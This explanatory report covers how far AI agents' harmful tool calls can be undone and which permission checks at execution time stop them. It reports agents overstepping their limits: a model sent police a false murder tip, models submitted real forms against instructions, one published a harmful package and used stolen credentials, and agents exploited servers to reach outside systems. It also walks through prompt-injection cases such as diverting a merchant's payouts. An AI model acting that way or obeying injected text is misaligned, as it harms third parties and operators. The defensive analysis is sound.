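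A bank wire is generally final once the recipient's bank has accepted it. After that, the sender's bank can only ask for the money back. People who pay by card can often dispute a charge for several months, which helps if an agent buys something with a company card but not if it diverts a payout. On most cryptocurrency networks, only the recipient can return a payment.

Suppose the payment company sends the merchant 3,000 dollars over ACH every banking day. An agent diverts the payouts on the first morning, and the merchant notices on day 12, after the twelfth payout. If each payout settles on the day it is due, the reversal period for a payout on day *s* ends on day *s* + 5, so on day 12 only the payouts of days 7 to 12 can still be reversed. The merchant has lost 36,000 dollars, and 18,000 dollars of that can no longer be reversed. The merchant may recover the other 18,000 dollars if the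 attacker hasn't moved it.

More generally, if the merchant notices after *n* daily payouts of *d* dollars each, and the reversal period is *w* banking days, the amount beyond reach is

*d* × max(0, *n* − *w* − 1).

A single call caused the whole loss, so the amount lost depends on how long the wrong account stays in place, not on how many calls the agent makes. A spending limit on the agent would not cap the loss, because changing the account moves no money.

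The payment company could hold all payouts for three banking days after any change of bank account and notify the merchant. Like delayed deletion, this gives somebody a chance to object before the money leaves. The notice should go to a person, not to the inbox that the support agent reads. Merchants who really have changed banks would also have to wait for their money, which could be a serious inconvenience for a small shop with wages to pay.

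### Messages and forms

A message can cause harm even if it contains nothing secret, because the recipient may act on it. Some mail programs offer "undo send", usually by holding each message for a few seconds before sending it. This delay is long enough for an employee to catch a typing mistake, but too short to review a morning of an agent's work. Once the message has arrived, the sender can normally only send a correction.

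On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model was working on example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about the homicide and had a tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank.

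Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not expressly prohibit submitting forms. The tip was still unauthorized in the ordinary sense, since nobody had asked Claude to contact the police. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but a detective who received the tip could not have known that.

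The police department flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. If they had received it, a detective might have spent hours on it or questioned an innocent person. A retraction could have stopped further work on the false lead, but it could not have recovered the lost time or undone the questioning. It would also have come late, because Anthropic discovered the submission only on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

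Anonymity makes a message like this harder to correct. The police could not write back to the sender, and they would need to match a retraction to the right tip before acting on it. Anthropic could help because it had the transcript. An operator that keeps no record of its agents' messages might not be able to identify the one it wants to withdraw.

Two other cases involved forms that a model should not have submitted. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form, but it submitted the real form when the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that this happened several times in the same evaluation. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

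In the second case, a clear instruction failed because the model was wrong about which click was final. A stricter prompt might not have corrected that belief. Whether an organisation can withdraw a form depends on the recipient. An agency might delete a mistaken application on request, but if it has already charged a fee or set a hearing date, a clerk will also have to refund the fee or cancel the hearing. If the same form was submitted several times, the organisation may have to withdraw each submission separately.

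Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of these and related cases as minimal. The police department's account supports that description in the case of the tip. Outsiders can't easily check most of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. According to Search Engine Journal, the company has since extended its cutoff of live internet access to cover all internal evaluations, but a merchant whose agent needs to use real websites cannot do the same.

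### Software published to everyone

Whoever publishes a file usually does not choose who receives it. If an agent posts a confidential supplier contract on the merchant's website, an employee can remove the contract, but search engines, archives and competitors may already have copies. If the published file is a program, other people's computers may also run it.

In one of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, but the registry was real. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it.

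Removing the package prevented new downloads, but it did not repair the 15 systems. One belonged to a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials through the package and used them to reach more of its infrastructure, a second intrusion that removing the package did not fix. Anthropic says the model did not know the company existed when it published the package.

An operator usually has no right to repair other people's systems, and logging in to clean up after its agent would be another unauthorized access unless the owner agreed. It can notify the owners and give them the evidence they need to make repairs themselves. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents disclosed in July, and neither had detected the activity. By September, Anthropic had notified all affected parties in the four incidents then known.

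The same applies to the test file on the Medicare portal. Deleting a small file takes seconds, but Services Australia first had to learn that the file existed and confirm that nothing else had changed. Its staff began checking the report on Monday 14 September and continued overnight. An agent can therefore cause days of work for another organisation even when it changes almost nothing.

### Permissions that enable later calls

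Some calls do little immediate damage but make further calls possible. Suppose an email to the merchant contains an instruction to add an outside accountant to the payment account, and the support agent follows it:

- At 10:00, the agent adds the outsider as an administrator.
- At 10:05, the outsider signs in and creates a new API key.
- At 10:20, the outsider uses the key to export the customer list.
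- At 11:00, an employee notices the unfamiliar administrator and removes the account.

At 11:00 the list of administrators is back to what it was before the agent's call. But the key the outsider created may still work, because some services attach keys to the company's account rather than to the person who created them. The outsider also has the customer list. The merchant has to disable the key, look for anything else the outsider created, and treat the customer list as disclosed.

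If an administrator can also edit or delete the activity log, the merchant may not be able to find all of these actions. Storing the log in another account, where administrators cannot change it, reduces this risk the way a separate backup does.

It makes more sense to rank a permission change by the most harmful action it enables than by its immediate effect. Adding an administrator moves no money and deletes nothing, so a company that ranks calls by immediate effect could easily place it below a ten-dollar refund, even though the new administrator may be able to issue thousands of refunds.

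The package incident is a documented example of the same mechanism, except that the model obtained existing credentials instead of a new permission. In both cases, it is best to respond before anyone uses the new access. Afterwards, the employee who discovers the problem has to trace every later action, some of which may have granted further access.

### Undo and compensation

A true *undo* restores the earlier state. *Compensation* is a second action that offsets the first without restoring that state. Restoring a deleted file from an exact copy is an undo. Refunding a customer whom an agent charged twice is compensation. The customer gets the money back, but the bank statement shows the extra charge and the refund, and another payment may have failed in the meantime for lack of funds. Correcting a false message, withdrawing a form and making an insurance payment are also compensation.

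Let *s* be the state before a call, and let *a*(*s*) be the state after it. An action *u* is a true undo if

*u*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.

This may not be enough if something else happens before the undo. Call that other event *b*. The undo still works cleanly only if

*u*(*b*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*).

The result must be the same as if the agent had never made its call and only the other event had occurred.

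Suppose an agent mistakenly changes the price of a kettle from 40 dollars to 4, and 30 customers buy one before an employee corrects it. Setting the price back restores the catalogue entry, but the 30 orders remain. The shop can compensate for the mistake by fulfilling the orders at a total of 1,080 dollars (30 × 36) below the usual price, or by cancelling them and disappointing 30 customers.

The changed payout account and the new administrator do not meet this condition either. An employee can restore the original setting at any time, but other actions depended on the wrong one while it was in place. An undo is therefore most useful soon after the call, before anybody has bought, paid or read anything because of it.

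An agent also needs permission to compensate for a mistake. An agent that has refunded the wrong customer might try to charge that customer's card again, which could do more harm than the original mistake. An agent that has sent a false message might disclose confidential details in its correction. A runtime that automatically allows corrections would create another route for unauthorized calls.

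### An early proposal for undo

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed GoEX, an agent runtime that carries out an action and then lets the user keep or reverse the result. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code or the call beforehand. For actions it cannot reverse, GoEX relies on *damage confinement*, which limits in advance what the agent can affect.

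For calls to web services, GoEX keeps a table that pairs actions with their reverse actions. If the table has no suitable reverse action, GoEX prompts a language model to write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong "at most once" for each new kind of call. One error may be acceptable for a chat message, but one failed undo is enough to lose a database or a month's revenue. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those actions.

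Even a simple undo call can have forbidden argument values. An agent might undo a message it sent on Slack, a workplace chat service, by deleting it. If the delete function takes the number of messages as an argument, the wrong number could also remove a colleague's messages.

GoEX offers two ways to undo changes to a database. In the first, a model writes a command that reverses the original one. GoEX tests the pair on a small imitation database, which a model also writes, so the test may miss a problem that occurs only in the real data. The second uses *transactions*, a standard database feature that groups changes and makes them permanent only when somebody *commits* them. GoEX keeps the transaction open until the user decides, then either commits the changes or rolls them back. This guarantees that changes the user rejects can be undone, but it slows the database and can make other users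 wait.

GoEX can use Git to store earlier versions of files, and it confines the agent to one directory that Git tracks. It can also save a local copy of an email before the agent deletes it. Neither method helps if the agent sends an email to the wrong person, the example Patil and colleagues use to introduce the problem. For email, they propose damage confinement, such as letting the agent read messages but not send them.

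GoEX also limits damage by releasing only the credentials that a task seems to need, which it identifies by searching the user's request for the names of services. If a request mentions Slack but not the bank, the agent gets only the Slack credential.

This works like capability gating and has the same limits. If an employee writes "clear this morning's tickets" without naming the payment company, the agent cannot divert the payout, but it also cannot issue the refunds the tickets call for. If the request names the company, the agent can use the credential with either account.

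According to OpenAI, its agent got into the Medicare portal without an account or password, so limiting credentials would not have kept it out. Patil and colleagues also suggest running generated code in an isolated environment with restricted network access. That could have prevented the intrusion only if the restriction applied to a public statistics site that the agent had a legitimate reason to visit.

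*GoEX* describes a design but does not measure how often model-written undo calls work or how much harm the confinement prevents. It is useful for understanding the options, but it is not evidence that they make agents safe. Its approach also depends on the user noticing a bad result in time. When a payout change succeeds, the agent reports an updated account number, and a busy employee may approve that result as readily as they would have approved the call.

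Two of the proposals in *GoEX* would help before an effect becomes final. The first is a *dry run*, in which a service shows what a call would do without doing it. If the website had offered one, Claude Haiku 4.5 could have completed the form without submitting it. The second is *atomicity*, in which either all the steps of a task take effect or none do. A runtime can provide this only if it can reverse every step it has completed.

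Many tasks include a step that nobody can reverse, so the sequence of steps matters. To settle a complaint, an agent might update the order record, issue a refund and email the customer. If it sends the email first and the refund then fails, the customer has received a false promise. If it leaves the email until last and the refund fails, no message has gone out and the runtime can still restore the order record. A developer can set the sequence in code for a routine task, but not easily for one that the agent plans as it goes.

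### Recovery routes and their limits

The table's time limits for payments are those of the networks discussed above. In the other rows, the practical limit is usually when somebody acts on the effect.

| Damage | Recovery route | Time limit | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed credential | Replace it and check how anyone used it | Before somebody uses it | Anything done with it before the replacement |
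| Other disclosed data | Delete known copies | None that guarantees recovery | Unknown copies and what readers remember |
| Payment | Cancel it, reverse it or ask for its return | Before it leaves; five banking days after settlement for an ACH reversal; often several months for a card dispute | Money the recipient has moved, fees and delay |
| Message | Hold it before sending, or send a correction | Often a few seconds for "undo send" | Whatever recipients did before the correction |
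| Official form | Withdraw or amend it | Depends on the recipient | Staff time, fees and decisions already made |
| Publication | Remove it and notify people who have copies | Before the first download | Copies and their effects, as on the 15 systems |
| Change to another organisation's system | Notify the owner, who makes the repair | Depends on when the owner finds out | Investigation costs and any damage in the meantime |
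| Permission change | Revoke it and anything created with it | Before somebody uses it | Data, money or access obtained in the meantime |

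## Checking permission at the moment of execution

Once a stranger has read a customer list or a recipient has spent a payout, the merchant cannot fully reverse the loss. The merchant therefore needs a check that refuses an unauthorized call before the tool runs. The check has to compare the call with a record of granted permissions, and standard firewall rules do not contain that record.

### How a call waits for a decision

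A WAF with a list of approved bank accounts is a simple policy enforcement point. In larger systems, the enforcement point holds the call while a separate *policy decision point* checks it against the policy and returns "allow" or "deny". One program can do both jobs.

When the model emits a record that names `update_payout_account`, the runtime passes the name and arguments to the enforcement point before running the tool. It also passes facts that did not come from the model, such as which employee is signed in. The decision point looks up the tool in the policy and tests the values. If the decision is "allow", the runtime executes the call. Otherwise the tool does not run, and the model receives a refusal that it can report to the employee.

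According to Surapani and colleagues, the chain of delegation determines how much authority is available for a call, and the origin of the text that prompted the call determines whether the call may use that authority. In their review of 89 sources, they name enforcement at the moment of execution as one of the two main unresolved problems.

The policy must be stored where the model cannot change it. The outsider's email can get the model to replace `acct_MERCHANT_001` with `acct_ATTACKER_999` in the proposed call, but it cannot change a list of allowed accounts that only the merchant's staff can edit. If the model could edit the list, the same email could make it add the attacker's account before proposing the call. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or during preparation, and that the policy stay fixed throughout the conversation.

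### Three places for the check

The merchant can put the check inside the application that runs the agent, beside it as a local proxy, or at a gateway that many agents share.

| Placement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | Can use the employee's request and the state of the task | Every application needs its own copy, and other code in the same process may call the tool directly |
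| Local proxy | Keeps the policy and credentials in a separate program | Has only the context that the runtime sends |
| Shared gateway | Gives many agents one policy and one log | Misses functions and shell commands that run on the agent's machine, and a fault can stop every agent |

In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) examined which part of an MCP system should stop which attack. They consider the host application especially suitable for stopping attacks because it has access to the tool schemas, the intended action and the state of the system. It is also the last place where a developer can add a check before a tool runs. Yet most defences they reviewed focus on the tools, and the host application remains one of the less protected parts.

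According to Mellafe Zuvic, where the check is placed does not affect security as long as every call with side effects passes through it and the model cannot influence the policy. The first condition is hard to meet, because the placement helps determine which calls pass through the check. For remote services, such as a payment company's, a gateway can enforce this condition by holding the only copy of the key. The company then refuses any call that bypasses the gateway, because the call has no valid credential.

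### ScopeGate, stage by stage

ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic proposes, combines both policy jobs in one program and uses no language model. The merchant's policy could look like this, with field names adapted from the published algorithm:

```yaml
update_payout_account:
  allowedArgs:
    account: [acct_MERCHANT_001]
  sideEffecting: true
  needsIdempotency: true

issue_refund:
  money: true
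  amountField: amount
  ceiling: 100
  sideEffecting: true
  needsIdempotency: true
```

For each call, ScopeGate runs these stages in order and stops at the first failure:

1. **Scope.** The tool must appear in the policy. Both payout calls pass.
2. **Permitted values.** Each restricted argument must have a value on its list. `acct_MERCHANT_001` passes. `acct_ATTACKER_999` is not on the list, so ScopeGate denies the diverted payout here.
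3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling. A payout change has no amount, so this stage does not apply to the remaining call.
4. **Idempotency.** An *idempotency key* is a label for one operation, which lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The key must come from the trusted runtime. If it is missing, ScopeGate denies the call.
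5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only a call that has passed every stage. Any error along the way also leads to a denial.

The authorized payout change passes, provided the runtime supplied a key. An account number that looks similar but contains an invisible character or a letter from another alphabet fails the second stage because it does not exactly match any entry on the list. The merchant does not have to predict an attacker's tricks, which a list of forbidden patterns would require.

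However, the example policy limits the amount of a refund but not its recipient, so it would allow a 100-dollar refund to a stranger. As with a WAF, preventing this requires looking up the order instead of checking a short list. ScopeGate's published algorithm also keeps no running total, so fifty ten-dollar refunds, each with its own key, would all pass.

### What the tests of ScopeGate establish

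Mellafe Zuvic tested the version of ScopeGate that runs inside the application, but not the local proxy or the gateway. None of the 48 prepared attempts to bypass it succeeded, including those that used altered spellings, values of the wrong data type, unusual amounts and missing keys.

The tests found a serious bug in an earlier prototype. Programs use the special value NaN ("not a number") for results such as zero divided by zero, and every ordinary size comparison with NaN is false. A rule that denies amounts greater than 100 therefore lets NaN through. The current rule requires the amount to be finite and within the allowed range, so it rejects NaN.

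In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as an attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each denial. It produced 29 unauthorized, 9 malformed and 2 harmless calls. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the 2 harmless ones. In a third test, ScopeGate denied none of 10 legitimate calls.

With no errors on 10 legitimate calls, the control could still wrongly deny up to about 26 percent of the merchant's legitimate calls, using the usual 95 percent limit. For the 29 unauthorized calls, the corresponding limit on the bypass rate is about 10 percent. Both limits assume random samples, which neither set was, so the true rates could be higher. Whoever built the control also wrote the 48 bypass attempts, and one model working for 40 rounds may have tried only a few ideas.

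Running many similar trials of a deterministic program adds little. The second stage returns the same result for `acct_ATTACKER_999` every time, as any programmer can confirm by reading the code. The results are useful for finding mistakes such as the NaN bug, but they do not show that a company's policy is correct or that every call reaches the check.

### Removing tools from the list

ScopeGate's first stage refuses calls to tools outside the policy. A filter can act earlier by removing those tools from the list the model receives. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) presents an MCP proxy that does this. Each tool has a label such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent's credential names its role. When the agent requests the list, the proxy returns only tools whose labels are allowed for that role. It checks again when a call arrives, in case the model calls a tool that was not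 on the list.

Uppala tested three small models on 200 adversarial tasks. In one task, an agent with an analytics role receives a message from someone who claims to be the chief financial officer and demands a $5,000 refund. The table shows the share of tasks in which a model chose an unauthorized tool.

| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, with an allowlist in the prompt | Unauthorized tools removed |
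|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Lee and Lee mistakenly cite the range from 48.5 to 68.5 percent as the result of controlling access by prompt alone. The models received no guidance in that condition. Uppala's abstract makes this mistake easy, because it states that models chose forbidden tools at these rates even when told not to. The figures for instructions in a prompt are in the middle column.

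Those figures may also be too high for ordinary use, because the main test forced the models to call a tool. In a separate test where models could decline, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99 percent of requests that it could not fulfil with its authorized tools, with either the allowlist or the filter. Those requests may have been easier to resist than the adversarial ones, however. The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because a model cannot choose a tool it is not offered.

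In a local test, the filter added a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to a request for the tool list. Its effect on legitimate tasks differed by model. Adding the filter raised Llama's completion rate from 73.6 to 82.1 percent but lowered Qwen's from 59.3 to 48.6 percent. The proxy refused no authorized call, so Uppala attributes these differences to how each model responded to a different list of tools.

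Like other capability gating, the filter keeps an analytics agent from using the payout tool, but the merchant's support agent needs that tool and can still call it with the attacker's account.

### Limits derived from the request

Fixed lists work badly for a request such as "clear this morning's tickets", because the permitted calls depend on the tickets. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to write limits for each task before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. That model receives only the user's request and tool schemas that the operator has reviewed. For each tool, it sets the kind of effect allowed, the number of uses and a rule for every argument. A rule can require an exact value from the request or a trusted record, require a value from a particular tool's result, or let the agent choose when the value does not affect authority.

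In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a stated amount to the recipient named in a particular bill, so the agent has to read the bill to find the account. A message from another source then supplies a different account. The tool and amount are still correct, but ToolFence refuses the payment because the account did not come from the bill. Ordinary software makes this comparison without using a model. It also tracks the stage of the task and how many more times the call is allowed, so it can refuse a refund attempted too early in the task or a second identical payment.

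If the first set of limits omits a necessary step, a separate model reviews the missing permission and can grant it for the current task. Letting models set permissions conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no policy may come from a model. This objection is weak for ToolFence's initial limits, because the model that writes them has not read the outsider's email, but it is stronger for later additions, because the email may have shaped the call under review. Li, Cao and Xiao acknowledge that attackers can spread instructions over several records, so that a harmful step looks necessary and the reviewer grants too much.

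They tested ToolFence on four benchmarks with different kinds of attack. The results here are for agents that ran on the model Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark and attack | Attack success without and with ToolFence | Legitimate tasks completed without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: planted instructions | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB: planted instructions and poisoned memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
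| MCPTox: poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

The last row matters most for a merchant whose agent works through long tickets, because almost three in ten attacks still succeeded. Like ToolFence, an earlier defence called CaMeL reached zero on AgentDojo. CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data and runs the plan in a restricted interpreter, but its agents completed only 43.1 percent of legitimate tasks.

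Another test measured how much each kind of limit contributes. Of 285 unauthorized proposals, a check on the tool alone let 254 through. Adding a check on the source of each value reduced this to 231, adding a check on the stage reduced it to 118, and counting uses reduced it to 5. The last two steps look especially effective partly because the researchers had added violations of those kinds. All five remaining cases came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". That user arguably authorized the payment, though under a false belief, and would need protection against fraud instead.

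*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes SARA, a similar check between the agent and its tools. It mainly adds a lasting record of where an action came from. If an instruction in an email supplies an account number, the agent might copy the number into a ticket and read it back later. SARA still traces the number to the email's instruction, so repetition alone does not turn it into evidence of permission. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63 percent of the time in the four main settings. SARA also relies on judgments about meaning, and the paper counts a wrong judgment that lets an attack through as a failure.

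### Pattern scans and human review

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines several checks in one gateway. Software inside the agent's application intercepts each call and pauses the agent. AEGIS then searches all the text in the call's arguments for 22 attack patterns, such as SQL injection. It also compares the call with the operator's rules and returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call goes to a person, who has up to five minutes to review the tool and its arguments.

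AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. All six false alarms were ordinary database queries with an "or" in their conditions. The attacks came from known categories, so the test shows little about how AEGIS handles new ones. The pattern scan is no better than a WAF at recognising a diverted payout. AEGIS could stop that call only if it had a rule on accounts or classed payout changes as risky enough for a person to review.

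### Signed tokens that carry the limits

The checks described so far keep the agent's limits in a policy. A *capability token* instead puts them in a signed record that the agent presents with its call. *CAPMAS* (2026) distinguishes capability tokens, which specify what the holder may do, from identity tokens, which mainly establish who the holder is.

The tokens in *AgentCap* (2026) have 13 fields, including the agent, action, resource, session, expiry time and number of permitted calls. Other fields list steps that must come first and combinations of actions that the agent may not perform. The signature prevents the agent from altering these fields. The gateway still has to check whether the token has been revoked, how many calls remain, whether the right agent is presenting it, and whether the requested action and resource match those in the token.

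A main agent can pass a narrower token to a sub-agent. *AgentCap* gives the conditions for this, where a prime marks the sub-agent's token:

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

When an agent delegates a permission to a sub-agent, the action *a* and resource *r* stay the same. The call budget *b* cannot increase, the expiry time *e* cannot be later, and the number of further delegations *d* must fall. These conditions limit each sub-agent separately. If a main agent with a budget of ten calls creates five sub-agents, each could receive ten calls, so the gateway should count all the sub-agents' calls against the original budget.

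*CAPMAS* uses tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. To restrict a token with signature *σ*₀ to one project area, the main agent computes

*σ*₁ = HMAC(*σ*₀, "domain=Projects"),

and passes on *σ*₁ with the restriction. HMAC is a function that is easy to compute forwards but infeasible to reverse. The sub-agent cannot recover *σ*₀ from *σ*₁, so it cannot remove the restriction.

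*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tested signed permissions for deleting files. The system rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records before they reached the model. In the remaining 600 trials, agents tried 83 times to delete a file outside a token's scope, but never succeeded. In 34 of these attempts, the path looked permissible but contained a link that led outside the scope, much like the junctions in the case of the 48,218 files. The system caught these attempts because it checked where each link led.

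The same study found a limit to this protection. In 31 of 42 other trials, a program with a valid token got the agent to delete files within the token's scope, because nothing checked whether anyone wanted the files deleted. A payout token has the same weakness if its resource field names the merchant's whole payment account. To stop the diverted payout, the token has to name the destination bank account.

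### Narrow credentials with short lives

Narrow credentials also limit the damage when a check fails. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, a small program between agents and tools, which issues short-lived tokens and checks every call. Each token works only for the agent that received it, and delegating a token can only reduce its permissions. Even an attacker who takes over an agent completely can use only the few permissions granted to that agent. In the paper's test, the broker blocked all four attacks, including a stolen token and a compromised sub-agent, while an ordinary runtime allowed all four. The test shows that the design can work, but four attacks are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

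If the support agent's token allows at most ten refunds of up to 100 dollars each and expires after an hour, the agent can refund at most 1,000 dollars with that token. This limit holds whether the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. The merchant must also control renewals, because an agent that can request a new token every hour can refund up to 24,000 dollars in a day.

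Short-lived tokens also reduce the risk from forgotten credentials. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have been useless if it had expired after the task Crane created it for. However, short-lived tokens depend on a service that issues them reliably, and an agent may stop halfway through a long task if it cannot renew its token.

### Who writes the policy

All these checks enforce somebody's description of what the agent may do. If an employee enters the wrong bank account, ScopeGate will refuse the right one. If the policy doesn't restrict refund recipients, every recipient passes. Small companies may not have anyone who understands both the business and the policy language well enough to notice such mistakes.

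AEGIS can use a model to translate rules from ordinary language into its own format. Lee and Lee argue that an agent may draft a policy but must never be able to publish one. In their design, the publishing system accepts a draft only if a person has approved it through a separate service that agents cannot reach.

A careful reviewer can still miss a harmful change. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a data-sharing agreement, and 75 of them changed what somebody could access or had to do. Six edits changed only the classification of a data field. Each of these six changed who had access, but an automatic comparison of policy texts passed them all because the wording of the policy stayed the same. A merchant could make the same mistake by changing an account from "unverified" to "verified" in its records without changing the rule that only verified accounts may receive payouts.

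A rule can also protect specific fields but miss similar information elsewhere. In Lee and Lee's tests, when agents had only a written instruction to withhold certain fields, the protected data reached the model in all 105 cases. With a constraint on the tool call, the data reached the model in none of 105. But when similar information appeared outside the named fields, such as in a free-text note, the constraint missed it in all seven cases they tried.

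### Routes around the check

A narrow payout tool offers little protection if the agent also has a shell. The agent could run a command that sends a request straight to the payment company, using a key stored on the same machine. The enforcement point would receive a call to `run_shell` with the command as its text argument. Checking that call would require determining everything the command might do, including the effects of any script it starts. AEGIS covers only calls that pass through the software it instruments and expressly excludes direct calls made outside it.

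Many agents, such as the support agent, do not need a shell. A coding agent usually does, so it should run in a sandbox that contains no payment keys or production passwords. A network firewall can then block all connections from the sandbox except those to the gateway. The gateway checks permission, so the firewall does not need to understand tool calls.

Even that arrangement depends on the software at the boundary, which needs the same care as any other exposed service. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access during a test, but they could download packages through an internal server. According to Lee and Lee's summary of the incident, the agents used this server to communicate with one another. They then reached the AI platform Hugging Face by exploiting unknown flaws in the server and in Hugging Face's own systems.

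### Permitted calls that do harm together

Suppose the merchant lets its agent copy files into shared folders and make those folders public, so that the agent can publish product brochures. If the agent copies the customer list into a shared folder and then makes that folder public, each call complies with the policy. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful sequences of seemingly innocent calls succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases on average across eight agents. All the defences it tested were instructions in the system prompt, so the result does not measure how well a check outside the model would work.

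Lee and Lee concede that their design does not solve this, because a check that considers each action alone "cannot see a plan". A check that also uses a record of earlier actions can do better. ToolFence tracks the stage of a task, and *AgentCap* can forbid particular combinations. The merchant could prohibit publishing any folder that contains customer data, or set a daily limit on refunds. But someone has to anticipate each harmful combination, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With 20 tools, there are 400 possible sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, without counting variations in the arguments.

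### People who approve too readily

The merchant can send doubtful calls to a person, but people get used to approving them. Li, Cao and Xiao cite a March 2026 Anthropic article reporting that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Most requests are probably legitimate, so accepting most of them isn't necessarily careless, but it is hard to stay alert when unauthorized requests are rare. If an employee reviews 40 requests a day and one in 1,000 is unauthorized, she will see one about every 25 working days.

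Fewer and better approval prompts should help. A request to "update payout account" with a long account number gives her little to judge. A more useful prompt would show that the account is not on the verified list, that the number came from a stranger's email, and that the original task was to answer tickets. The software should collect these facts itself, because a summary from the agent could repeat the attacker's explanation. The approval must also apply only to the exact values she saw, as Google's repaired confirmation step ensures.

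For a payout change, a second person could call the bank or the owner on a known number. The call takes several minutes, but the merchant rarely changes its account. Doing the same for every ten-dollar refund would usually cost more than the refund itself.

### Delay and refused work

Deterministic checks add little delay. AEGIS took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check a call, while a language model often needs seconds to generate one. Checks that use additional models are slower. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time per task rose from 6.31 seconds without a defence to 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. Customers waiting for an email would hardly notice ToolFence's four extra seconds, but a pause that long from a voice agent would be annoying.

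Refusing legitimate work can be the larger problem. If AEGIS's rate of false alarms applied to the merchant's 1,000 calls a day, it would wrongly flag 12 of them. ToolFence also reports a test without the model that reviews missing permissions, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Attack success fell only slightly, from 5.1 to 4.8 percent. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 percent, below the 40.1 percent it completed with no defence. Removing the rules on arguments instead raised attack success to 24.0 percent.

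A company can reduce this trade-off by applying different checks to different calls. Reading an order requires little more than checking that the tool is permitted and the customer matches. A refund requires checking the amount against a limit and confirming the recipient, and a payout change requires a verified account and a person's approval. If the checks block too much ordinary work, employees may give the agent a broader credential, which would defeat the purpose of the checks.

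### Tighter limits at US banks

Some large companies have begun to adopt parts of this approach. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (23 November 2026) describes changes at several large and mid-sized US banks after the Hugging Face incident. It reports that no bank had suffered such an incident, but several set up teams to look for similar weaknesses.

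The banks are giving their internal agents narrower credentials and access to fewer systems. They are also limiting how long an agent can run and how much work it can do, which resembles the expiry times and call budgets in capability tokens. They keep passwords and activity records where agents cannot access them, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did. One source told Reuters that banks also need to record which systems an agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved it.

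Banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. Without such detection, an agent could exceed its own narrow permissions by using the employee's broader ones, and its actions would be logged as the employee's.

They are also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it started. A kill switch is too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but it could stop an agent that works for hours. Shutting down an agent can interrupt a bank's work, so banks are testing other ways to keep loan processing and fraud detection running.

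The report relies largely on unnamed sources, does not specify which banks adopted which measures, and gives no figures on whether the measures work. The measures it describes mostly restrict which systems and activities an agent can reach, and it does not mention checks on the values in individual calls. An agent with narrow access to a payments system could therefore still send money to the wrong account, unless the bank's existing payment controls catch it.
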